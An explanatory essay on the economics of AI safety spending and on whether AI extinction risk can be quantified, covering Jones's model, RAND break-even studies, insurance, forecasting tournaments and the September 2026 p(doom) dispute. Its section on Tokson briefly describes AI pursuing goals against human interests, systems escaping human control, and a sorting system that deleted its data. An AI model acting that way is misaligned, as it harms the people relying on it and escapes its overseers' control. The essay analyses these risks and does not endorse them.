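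Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, reports that Jones recommends spending at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. Jones declines to name an exact figure but says it is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

### A problem with the arithmetic

The 15.8% figure is inconsistent with Jones's own valuation of the lives at stake. He estimates that, ten years from now, the average American's remaining life will be worth about 120 times a year's income. Eliminating all of the removable risk, which is half a percentage point, is therefore worth 0.5% × 120 = 60% of one year's GDP. Spending 15.8% of GDP each year for ten years would remove only two-thirds of that risk, a benefit worth 40% of a year's GDP. It would cost 158% of a year's GDP, about four times as much.

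The mismatch seems to arise because the model calculates the fall in risk from ten years of spending but compares the benefit with only one year of lost consumption. If all ten years count as a cost, the first dollar at Jones's baseline buys about 42 cents' worth of safety (ln 2 × 0.6), and the best amount to spend is zero. Spending nothing would also be best in most of the simulations.

This doesn't mean safety spending is a waste, because the baseline value of ξ is a guess. The table uses Jones's other baseline values and the full cost, and varies how much money it takes to halve the removable risk. A year's GDP is about $31 trillion.

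| Total spending that halves the removable risk | Best spending per year for ten years |
|---|---|
| $31 trillion (Jones's baseline) | nothing |
| $7.8 trillion | $570 billion |
| $3.1 trillion | $640 billion |
| $310 billion | $170 billion |
| $31 billion | $27 billion |

As safety gets cheaper, the best amount to spend on it rises and then falls, because once safety is cheap, a modest sum removes nearly all the risk that money can remove. Jones's recommendation of $310 billion a year is reasonable for some values of the cost of safety and far too high for others.

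In computer security, Gordon and Loeb showed in 2002 that, under broad assumptions, the best amount to spend on protection never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026). Jones's formula for risk has the same property. At his baseline, the expected loss is 60% of a year's GDP, so the limit is 22% of a year's GDP, or 2.2% a year for ten years, however effective the spending is. Justifying more spending requires assuming a larger risk or putting a higher value on what extinction would destroy, for example by counting future generations.

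Growiec and Prettner (2025) reach a higher figure in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They find that even at a risk of about 1%, a planner acting for society would give up at least 10% of consumption every year, forever, to avoid an AI catastrophe. But they compare risky AI with a world in which the payment makes a good outcome certain, so their figure is the value of complete safety, which no available measure provides. Their baseline also assumes that AI would raise economic growth to 30% a year, so the future that the payment protects is extraordinarily rich.

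In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley make the more cautious claim that standard cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, even without considering the interests of distant generations. The claim is easiest to defend for the first few billion dollars. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion, so $1 billion is well spent if it lowers the chance of extinction by 3 in 10 million. Early spending may also achieve more than later spending, since researchers can start with the cheapest improvements.

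### RAND's break-even studies

Since nobody knows how effective the spending is, an analyst can use break-even analysis to estimate how effective it would have to be to justify its cost. RAND has published two studies along these lines. It describes the October 2025 study as an analysis of what must be true for the benefits of preventing, mitigating and responding to AI risks to justify the costs. In that study, Brian Jackson and David Frelinger used past cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters to construct plausible AI incidents. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) reports that those incidents' costs ranged from millions of dollars to billions or more.

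The second study, from March 2026, is *Reality Checking a Major National R&D Investment in AI Trustworthiness, Safety, and Security*. According to a summary on the discussion website Society Speaks (2026), it examines whether a large national research programme could be justified across a range of plausible assumptions about risks, benefits and costs.

Suppose such a programme costs $10 billion, about three times the $3.3 billion that the US federal government invested in non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2025, according to *Innovation Lightbulb*, a briefing from the Washington think tank CSIS. The programme breaks even if the loss it might prevent, multiplied by the reduction in the probability of that loss, equals $10 billion.

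| Loss | Reduction in probability needed to break even |
|---|---|
| $100 billion | 10 percentage points |
| $1 trillion | 1 percentage point |
| $10 trillion | 0.1 percentage points |
| Death of every American ($3,400 trillion) | 0.0003 percentage points |

How hard it is to reduce the probability of the $1 trillion loss by one percentage point depends on the starting probability. If it is 20%, the programme has to remove a twentieth of it, and if it is 2%, the programme has to halve it. If it is 0.5%, a one-point reduction is impossible, so no programme could be worth $10 billion on these grounds alone. If companies would have made half of the same discoveries at the same time anyway, the research has to lower the probability by two points for the programme to be responsible for one.

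There is little evidence about how well safety measures work. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, call the effectiveness of legal and policy measures uncertain, and they used a panel of 24 American experts to identify the most promising ones. Such a panel can help a government choose between measures, but its opinions are weak evidence that a measure lowers the probability of harm by 1 percentage point rather than 0.1.

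### The cost of complying with rules

Companies can estimate what compliance costs them, so people who want fewer AI rules have better data for that part of their case. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that a typical high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, would cost about €170,000, and that meeting the requirements would cost its supplier €6,000 to €7,000. Checking compliance could add €3,000 to €7,500, and an organisation using the system might spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

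On these figures, the supplier's costs are 5% to 9% of the system's price. But the estimate predates the Act's rules for general-purpose models. It also leaves out the value customers lose when companies launch products late in Europe, or never launch them there.

In 2024, California's privacy regulator estimated that a set of draft rules would cost businesses $3.5 billion in the first year, one of the larger official estimates in the United States. It later narrowed the rules. The total is a poor guide to the cost of AI regulation in general, because the package combined rules on automated decisions with cybersecurity audits and privacy requirements.

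State laws on catastrophic risk, such as California's SB 53, apply to far fewer companies. If ten developers each spent $10 million a year complying with such a law, the total would be $100 million a year. The law would break even by preventing one $1 billion catastrophe, roughly the smallest that SB 53 covers, every ten years. Even if the true cost were five times higher, the law would have to prevent only one such catastrophe every two years, or one $10 billion catastrophe every 20 years. Compliance costs alone are therefore a weak objection to a law of this kind, if it has some effect on safety.

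### The cost of delay

Lost benefits could be much larger than compliance costs. The Technology Policy Institute's *TPI Comments on Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) argues that governments must weigh any restriction on AI against the innovation and benefits it might prevent. This standard cost-benefit reasoning matters most for systems that save lives. Suppose that driverless cars would prevent 10,000 road deaths a year. Delaying them by six months for more testing would then result in 5,000 additional deaths, a loss of $71 billion at the Department of Transportation's value of $14.2 million per death prevented. The extra testing is worthwhile only if it prevents more harm than that, for example by finding a fault that would have affected the whole fleet.

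For more powerful AI, the benefits of going ahead include faster economic growth. In a 2024 paper, Jones considered an AI that would raise growth to 10% a year but might kill everyone. According to *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025), Jones found that the growth outweighs the risk only if people have close to logarithmic utility, meaning that each doubling of income adds about the same wellbeing, or if they expect AI to lengthen their lives greatly.

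A rough calculation shows that delaying AI is much harder to justify if AI would lengthen lives. A year's delay that costs 1% of GDP, or $310 billion, breaks even if it lowers the chance that all Americans die by 0.009 percentage points. But about 3 million Americans die each year. If AI would halve that number, a year's delay would lead to 1.5 million more deaths, or 0.44% of the population. To break even, the delay would then have to lower the chance that all Americans die by 0.44 percentage points, about 50 times as much. Counting years of life instead of lives would reduce this threshold, because most people who die in a given year are old.

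In Jones's 2024 model, the choice is between accepting the risk and doing without the AI. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, an essay that extends the model, adds the option of pausing to work on safety. It also allows for economic growth without advanced AI, and finds that this weakens the case for accepting high levels of risk, because people give up less by pausing if they are getting richer in the meantime.

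Delay can also increase risk. Aschenbrenner and Trammell suggest that humanity may be in a dangerous period in which it can build deadly technologies but is not yet rich enough to protect itself adequately. If so, faster growth could shorten that period. This supports speeding up a new technology only if the technology makes people safer sooner than it creates new dangers, and whether AI would do so is disputed.

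### Losing ground to competitors

Delay can also make a developer lose customers and a country lose economic or military power, and it prevents little harm if a rival releases an equally dangerous model anyway. Jones describes this to Gilson as a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company races although all would be better off going slower. In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reach a similar conclusion about the wider race. In their model, the incentives favour speed until the competitors can coordinate based on a shared understanding of the risks.

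The same safety measure can therefore fail a cost-benefit test for one company and pass it for a group of countries. An analyst who counts falling behind competitors as a cost should also report the result if those competitors adopt the measure too. Otherwise the analyst is assuming that coordination is impossible, when the real decision may be whether to attempt it.

Jackson replies to the competition argument more directly. He expects AI accidents to become a normal part of economic life, so he argues that the winner will be whoever gains the most benefit after subtracting the damage, not necessarily whoever reaches advanced AI first. In his illustration, a runner-up that gets the technology later but suffers 5% less damage eventually overtakes the leader.

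How soon this happens depends on the size of the damage. In the table, AI brings each country $100 billion a year in benefits, and the runner-up starts five years late.

| Leader's yearly damage | Leader's net benefit per year | Runner-up's net benefit per year | Runner-up overtakes after |
|---|---|---|---|
| $98 billion | $2 billion | $6.9 billion | 7 years |
| $50 billion | $50 billion | $52.5 billion | 105 years |
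| $20 billion | $80 billion | $81 billion | 405 years |

Being slightly safer is worth more than a five-year lead if damage consumes nearly all the benefits, but a 5% advantage is almost worthless as a competitive strategy if damage is modest. Jackson says that managing risk gives less of an advantage in the milder scenarios, and that incidents so far have caused relatively modest damage.

### Losses with no upper limit

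All of these calculations multiply a probability by a loss. In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman showed, in work on climate change, that the product can be infinite if extreme losses become rarer too slowly as they get larger.

Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance each year of an AI accident that costs at least $1 billion, and that the chance of one costing more than x is

P(loss > x) = 0.1 × ($1 billion / x)^α

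As in the limits on large accidents, α sets how quickly losses become rarer as they grow. With α = 0.5, losses ten times as large are only about three times rarer. The table gives the expected loss per year if the analyst ignores losses above a chosen cap.

| α | Capped at $1 trillion | Capped at $1,000 trillion | No cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $0.2 billion | $0.2 billion | $0.2 billion |
| 1 | $0.8 billion | $1.5 billion | infinite |
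| 0.5 | $6.2 billion | $200 billion | infinite |

If the probability of a loss greater than x is proportional to x^(−α) for large x, the expected loss is infinite when α is 1 or less, because the possible losses grow at least as fast as their probabilities shrink. Records of past accidents are rarely enough to determine α, because estimating it requires data on the largest accidents, which almost never happen.

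Weitzman's own argument concerned wellbeing more than dollars. He assumed that limited data leave a thick tail of very bad outcomes, and that an extra dollar becomes infinitely valuable to people as they approach having nothing. Under these assumptions, society should be willing to give up almost everything today to protect itself against the worst outcomes.

William Nordhaus objected that this depends on a particular mathematical formula for wellbeing, which economists had never tested near total ruin. People also don't behave as if it were true, since they spend little on stopping asteroids. Robert Pindyck added that once the analyst limits how much an extra dollar can be worth, a thick tail need not justify more spending than a thin one. An infinite expected loss also gives no guidance when there are dangers on both sides. If delaying AI also carries some small chance of an unlimited loss,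 perhaps because AI would have prevented a pandemic, the analyst has to compare one infinity with another.

In practice, analysts cap the loss. Jones's model treats extinction as the worst outcome and gives it a finite value, which is reasonable because the number of people alive is finite. But the choice of cap can then determine the result. Raising it from $1 trillion to $1,000 trillion multiplies the expected loss by more than 30 in the last row of the table, but makes no difference in the first. An analyst who uses a cap should therefore justify its value and show how changing it affects the result.

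### What insurers' prices reveal

Insurance premiums seem to be an independent check on these estimates, because an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. In 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London began selling cover, through a start-up called Armilla, for losses caused by faulty chatbots. A policy might pay out if the accuracy of a chatbot's answers to questions fell from 95% to 85%. Insurers can price this risk because testers can measure the chatbot's accuracy.

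Other insurers were withdrawing from AI risks. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related liabilities from some policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026.

An insurer may exclude AI losses even if it thinks they are unlikely, because many could occur at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies that use AI, and each has a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million. If their failures are independent, the insurer pays for about 100 losses a year and can set a premium to cover them. If they all use the same model and it fails for all of them at once, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion about once a century. The average is $100 million a year in both cases,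 but in the second case the insurer could go bankrupt in its first year.

A premium also reflects only part of the harm. Insurers pay up to a fixed limit, and only for losses that the policy names. If a policy pays at most $25 million, its price is the same whether the worst accident would cost $50 million or $50 billion. The price of liability insurance also leaves out harm to people who can't successfully sue the policyholder, and it leaves out human extinction because no insurer would survive to pay claims. Premiums are therefore useful evidence about frequent, moderate losses, such as those from a chatbot's bad advice, but almost no evidence about the catastrophes that concern Jones.

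*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes that the US government extend its terrorism exercise for insurers to severe AI risks. But a price that the government requires an insurer to calculate is weaker evidence than one at which the insurer has agreed to pay claims.

### Testing the weakest input

A cost-benefit result is trustworthy if it holds across the whole plausible range of its most uncertain input. For most AI safety measures, that input is how much the measure reduces the risk. Suppose experts think a $10 billion research programme would lower the chance of a $1 trillion loss by between 0.1 and 3 percentage points. The net result could be anywhere from a loss of $9 billion to a gain of $20 billion, so a best guess in the middle of the range is not enough to decide whether to fund the programme.

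A cheaper measure can pass even when its effect is very uncertain. If a $50 million testing programme would lower the same chance by between 0.01 and 0.1 percentage points, its benefit is between $100 million and $1 billion. The programme passes even at the low end, where it would still break even if the loss were half as large.

When the result changes within the range, a government can still avoid an all-or-nothing choice. Gibson and Tang recommend treating AI regulation as a real option, an investment the government can expand, revise or abandon as evidence arrives. Suppose the research programme has a 30% chance of preventing $30 billion in expected losses and a 70% chance of achieving nothing. Committing the whole $10 billion at once loses $1 billion on average (0.3 × 30 − 10). If the government first spends $1 billion on a pilot that reveals whether the research works, and the other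 $9 billion only if it does, it gains $5.3 billion on average (0.3 × (30 − 9) − 1).

Waiting for evidence is useful only if the evidence arrives before the harm. If the pilot took five years and the danger was three years away, the government would have to commit the money without knowing whether the research worked.

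## The objection that AI risks cannot be quantified

Scenario models and break-even analysis both need somebody to supply a probability, or at least judge whether one is plausible. Many people think nobody can do this for the worst harms of AI. Their objection reached a mass audience in September 2026, after a researcher at a leading AI company publicly estimated the probability that AI would kill everyone.

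### The dispute of September 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading developers of gambling with people's lives. His post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly backed Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. People in the industry call such an estimate a "p(doom)", for "probability of doom". Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, has said 10% to 20%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, sees a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly".

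Axios suggests that inside an AI company, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Outsiders understood it as they would a 10% chance that their plane will crash.

The figures also changed as people repeated them. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, complains that Hubinger's 10% sounds more scientific than it is, but says it covers the period to 2030 instead of the next decade, which would more than double the yearly risk. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes Amodei's 25% chance of things going really badly as a chance of human extinction, although things could go really badly without killing everyone. Nobody can compare an estimate with a risk limit without knowing which harm it covers and over what period, and both sides were careless about this.

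The argument continued in November, when Pinker (2026) disagreed with the blogger Scott Alexander in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*. Alexander has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at between one in five and one in three. He had challenged Pinker to a public debate for money, and Pinker declined, saying that competitive debates are a poor way to find the truth.

### Four different claims

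People who say that AI risk cannot be quantified may mean any of four things, and each has different consequences for a risk limit.

Some people who make this objection mean that no real number exists. Gold (2026) points out in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and that no established field has a record of predicting one. Hinton comes close to agreeing. In an interview quoted in Harford's *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), he called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". On Kaplan and Garrick's account, the claim is literally false, because a probability expresses a degree of confidence and anyone can state one. Gold's point is that no expertise supports the number. If so, neither a developer nor a regulator can prove whether the developer's risk is below a strict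 limit.

Others accept that estimates exist but consider them too unreliable for policy. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make the fullest version of this argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They do not object in principle to assigning a probability to a unique event, so on their view governments should ignore today's estimates but could use better ones.

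A third complaint is that the numbers mislead by looking precise. Shendruk makes this complaint, as does Wright (2026) in *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*. Narayanan and Kapoor add that experts turn vague fears into exact-looking figures, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. Their example is Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission and considered herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. This complaint is about presentation, so an expert can largely answer it by giving a range and explaining the reasons for it.

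Carpenter and colleagues hold that analysts cannot even list the harmful events AI might cause. This goes beyond Knightian uncertainty, because AI may cause harms that nobody has imagined. Drug regulators are better off because doctors know what liver damage looks like, even if regulators don't know how often a new medicine causes it. Medicine took more than a century to develop the vocabulary and reporting systems for counting such harms.

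An incomplete list of the ways AI could cause harm is a serious problem for estimating the risk, but less of a problem for setting a limit. A limit on the chance that AI kills a tenth of the world's population covers every way that could happen, including ways nobody has thought of.

### No precedents, no theory, and guesses far apart

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government that restricts what people may do owes them an explanation, and that a probability alone is not enough. Nobody would prepare for an alien landing, for example, just because two people put its probability at 80%. A forecaster can support a probability with past cases, a theory or personal judgement, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that all three fail for extinction by AI.

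Insurers estimate a driver's risk of an accident by looking at similar drivers, and choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20%. For AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as precedents. Narayanan and Kapoor say that none of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties. They admit that the difference between AI and insurance is one of degree, since no event has a single correct set of precedents.

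A good theory can make up for missing precedents. Nobody has recorded an asteroid strike large enough to ruin harvests worldwide, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones. They know how frequency falls with size, so they can estimate how often large strikes occur. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how much dust would darken the sky. No known law connects small AI accidents with large ones. Some researchers have estimated how much computation a human-level AI would need by assuming that it needs about as much as a brain. That assumption is much shakier than the physics of asteroids, and it doesn't help estimate the risk of losing control of such an AI.

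That leaves judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor turn to the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the tournament ran from June to October 2022 and brought together experts on the risks in question and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another, with money as an incentive. These were their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100.

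| | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

Narayanan and Kapoor stress that the estimates differ at least a hundredfold, comparing the more worried AI experts' estimate of 12% with the less worried superforecasters' estimate of nearly zero. The two groups' medians are only eight times apart. Even that gap is too wide for someone applying a limit of, say, 1%, because the typical superforecaster would put the risk well under the limit and the typical AI expert would put it at three times the limit.

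The forecasters gave written reasons for their estimates, but few changed their minds during the tournament, and their estimates still differed at the end. Few used quantitative models, and much of what they wrote was speculation, such as the idea that an AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run better. A follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that went well beyond AI.

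### How many forecasts would expose an exaggerator?

A policymaker could still trust the forecasters who had been right most often. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that one cannot tell from a forecaster's track record whether they exaggerate rare dangers, and they support this with a calculation.

Two hypothetical forecasters, F and G, both know the true probability of every event they are asked about, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, so G overstates every risk smaller than that. By one calculation, each would have to make about 100 million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of scoring better under one common scoring rule, and a trillion under another.

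The rule behind the first figure is the logarithmic score. Someone who gave an event a probability q scores ln q if it happens and ln(1 − q) if it doesn't. Write ε for G's floor of 0.01. F can gain a lead only on events with p below ε, and F's expected lead on such an event is

p ln(p/ε) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − ε)) ≈ p ln(p/ε) + ε − p

Integrating from p = 0 to p = ε gives the average lead over all questions:

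−ε²/4 + ε²/2 = ε²/4 = 0.000025 per question

Narayanan and Kapoor compare a lead of this size with the chance variation in each forecaster's score, which they estimate has a variance of about 0.1 per question. Averaged over N questions, this variation has a standard deviation of √(0.1/N). The lead is detectable only if this is much smaller than ε², so N must be on the order of 1/ε⁴, which is 100 million.

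The calculation assumes that F and G answer different questions, so either may get a luckier set. But anyone comparing them would ask both the same questions. F and G would then give identical answers to 99% of the questions and get identical scores on them, so the luck on those questions would cancel out. The relevant variance is that of the difference between their scores. Ignoring much smaller terms, it is the integral of p (ln(p/ε))² from 0 to ε, which is also ε²/4, so the standard deviation per question is ε/2.

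After N questions, F's expected lead is N × ε²/4 and its standard deviation is √N × ε/2. For a 95% chance that F is ahead, the lead must be 1.645 standard deviations:

N = 1.645² × 4/ε² = 10.8/ε² ≈ 108,000

This calculation assumes that luck follows a bell curve, which makes the answer slightly too low. The other rule, the Brier score, squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome. Under that rule, the same steps give about 81,000 instead of a trillion.

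Nobody has a record of 108,000 forecasts. The tournament's organisers had 38 questions with known answers when they checked its accuracy in 2025. So the conclusion still holds for any ordinary mix of questions, though by a margin about a thousand times smaller.

The correction also suggests a way to test forecasters with far fewer questions, because only 1% of the 108,000 questions, or about 1,080, separate F from G. An organiser could ask only about unlikely events, and AI forecasters could answer a thousand such questions cheaply. Gross exaggeration would take even fewer questions to detect. If a forecaster keeps giving 1% to independent events whose true chance is one in a million, then by the 3/n rule we could reject the 1% after about 300 of them fail to happen. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far when they call this kind of error undetectable. Their earlier objection is stronger,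 because good calibration on unlikely coups and earthquakes is not evidence that a forecaster can estimate the risk of extinction by AI.

### Are the estimates too high?

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that AI risk forecasters are biased. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI will change the world, and in parts of the AI safety community a high p(doom) has become a sign of commitment. Many forecasters also have ties to effective altruism, a movement that is very concerned with extinction. Averaging forecasts won't remove a bias that most of the forecasters share.

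They also blame the scoring rule. Under the logarithmic score, someone who gives 0% to an event that then happens loses infinitely many points, so an unsure forecaster does better to lean high. Suppose a forecaster finds risks of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 equally believable. The best answer under the rule is their average, about 5%, although the midpoint in orders of magnitude is about 0.3%.

Whether 5% is inflated depends on how it is used. A reader who thinks it is the most likely value will be misled. But an analyst calculating expected deaths should use this average, because a 50% chance that the risk is 10% matters a great deal when everyone could die.

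### Acting without a precise number

In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, argues against Narayanan and Kapoor that governments have never waited for precise probabilities before acting. They regulate genetic modification and prepare for pandemics using rough estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that the state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Tokson replies that this principle would rule out many existing laws.

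*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes a similar point about the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching. Those engineers had no large statistical trials to go on either. The paper argues that rough and contested probabilities are unavoidable when doing nothing is one of the options. It also addresses a standard worry, known as Pascal's mugging, that anyone could then block any project by alleging a tiny chance of an enormous disaster. It replies that the probabilities people claim for AI are far from tiny. That reply assumes the claimed probabilities deserve some weight, which Narayanan and Kapoor deny.

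Tokson argues more narrowly that the estimates do have a basis. Extinction by AI is unprecedented, but it would require three steps that have precedents. Someone would have to build an AI more capable than people, the AI would have to pursue goals that conflict with human interests, and the conflict would have to end in extinction. A forecaster can estimate the probability of the first step from fields where machines already outperform people, the second from documented cases such as a system trained to sort data quickly that deleted it all, and the third from the species that humans and invasive animals have wiped out. The forecaster then multiplies the three probabilities.

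The method structures the disagreement but doesn't reduce it. Suppose reasonable people put the chance of building such an AI this century between 20% and 90%, the chance that its goals conflict with ours between 5% and 50%, and the chance that this ends in extinction between 1% and 50%.

- Lowest: 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.01%
- Highest: 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 22.5%

The two results are more than 2,000 times apart, a wider gap than in the tournament. The precedents also need interpreting. Tokson notes that species now die out at 100 to 1,000 times the historical rate. If one species in a million normally disappears each year, this gives a typical species a 1% to 10% chance of disappearing within a century. But nobody knows whether humans facing a superior AI would fare like a typical species, like rats, which thrive alongside humans, or like the dodo, which humans drove to extinction.

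Tokson also relies on a survey in which a majority of AI experts gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or an equivalent outcome. The median AI expert in the tournament gave 3%. Expert opinion evidently depends on which experts answer and how the question is asked, and Narayanan and Kapoor criticise surveys of this type because worried researchers may be more likely to reply.

### What a forecast is good for

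Even a poor estimate can be useful if people revise it as evidence comes in. In December 2021, users of the forecasting website Metaculus put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34%. They raised it to 45% by late January and 70% by 11 February, while commentators were publishing confident articles on both sides. The invasion began on 24 February. Readers could learn more from the changes in the estimate than from its level. The comparison with AI risk is limited, because wars have plenty of precedents and this question was answered within three months.

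Numbers also let people who disagree say in advance what would change their minds. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and a worried colleague puts it at 10%. If both had only called it "unlikely", they might not have noticed that they disagreed. Both accept that an AI system shutting down a national power grid would be five times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. If that happened, the sceptic's estimate would rise to 0.5% and the colleague's to 36% under Bayes' theorem. They would still disagree, by a wide margin, but a regulator would know which event to watch for.

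A correct number can still be little help in deciding what to do. Harford retells the story of a mainframe computer company that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. The forecast may have been accurate, but the company had not asked whether people would get that power from mainframes or from laptops and games consoles. Similarly, a government that knew for certain that the risk from AI was 5% would still not know whether to guard against engineered viruses or against systems that escape human control.

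Forecasters must also state which precautions their estimates assume. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gave the example of an asteroid. If astronomers were certain they could deflect it, the chance of extinction would be almost zero, but it would be absurd to conclude that they needn't deflect it. An analyst can calculate the risk from an asteroid if nobody intervenes, but the equivalent baseline for AI is hard to define because developers make their systems more controllable partly in order to sell them. A forecaster may give a low figure because they expect strict regulation, and a politician may then cite that figure as a reason not to regulate.

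### Doubt in both directions

Another reader pointed out to Narayanan and Kapoor that their objection applies to a risk estimate of 0.01% as much as to one of 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor also say in the same essay that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk of extinction. That is also a judgement about probabilities, and it has no better precedents to support it than the judgements they reject.

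Their partial defence is to accept that forecasters might underestimate the risk but place the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom. Their main disagreement with Tokson is over who should bear that burden, which no forecast can settle. Societies put it on critics for most products, but on the maker for new drugs and nuclear plants. One argument for treating AI like a drug is that the people exposed to the risk have not agreed to it, though banning a useful technology also harms people without their agreement.

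### The record of AI forecasts since 2022

Narayanan and Kapoor thought that if any forecasts deserved weight, it was those of superforecasters, because specialists tend to forecast worse than people trained in forecasting. Later results have weakened the case for preferring superforecasters on questions about AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the 169 participants' answers to the 38 questions resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters were further off. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities both groups had assigned to the scores that language models later reached on three tests.

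| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |

The same pattern continued in the 18 months of forecasts scored in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. Todd, who had been more optimistic than most, had given AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027, and now calls that estimate "woefully off".

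Todd's evidence gives only limited support to the conclusion that the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction is also too low. All the forecasts concern what AI can do, how much people use it and how much it earns, rather than whether it kills anyone. They bear on only one of Tokson's three steps, whether somebody builds a very capable AI. If the superforecasters had put that chance at half what it should be, correcting it would raise their extinction estimate to 0.76%, still a quarter of the AI experts' median. Faster progress could also raise the probabilities of the other two steps by leaving less time to make AI safe, but nobody has scored a forecast of that.

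The errors are not independent either. Most of the forecasts were too conservative for the same reason, faster progress since 2024, so a dozen errors are closer to one piece of evidence than to twelve. The forecasters did better when asked about wider effects. Most of them, including Todd, expected little change in GDP or employment by now, and there has been little.

*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. The Forecasting Research Institute has a group of these systems estimate the chance that AI will cause disasters of various sizes. Harford reports that they put the chance of AI causing roughly a billion deaths below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. A panel of human experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.3% and 2% for the same dates.

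The agreement offers limited reassurance, because AI forecasters miss the same things human forecasters do. Alexander notes that earlier in the summer of 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. AI forecasters have also been weaker at the conditional questions regulators most need answered, such as how a risk would change if a law passed.

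### When the argument may be wrong

Whoever claims that a risk is tiny faces an additional difficulty, which Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out for asteroids and particle accelerators. An expert who calculates a probability has really calculated it on the assumption that the argument contains no serious mistake. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

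P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Its argument looks solid, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it has a hidden flaw, and if it does, the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. The possibility that the argument is sound contributes about one in a billion to the total risk. The possibility that it is flawed contributes 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total is therefore about 1,000 times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

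A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is a low estimate. One statistical study estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers if every journal's papers got as much scrutiny as those in leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Mistakes can enter through the theory, the model that applies it, or the arithmetic. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

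The correction changes large estimates far less than very small ones. Suppose an argument has an even chance of being flawed, and that the risk is 1 in 1,000 if it is. If the argument gave a risk of 10%, the correction halves it to about 5%. If it gave one in a million, the correction raises it about 500-fold, to 1 in 2,000. Doubt about the analysis therefore weakens a claim of great safety far more than a claim of moderate danger. Ord and colleagues note that the same doubt lowers the estimate when an argument claims that disaster is nearly certain.

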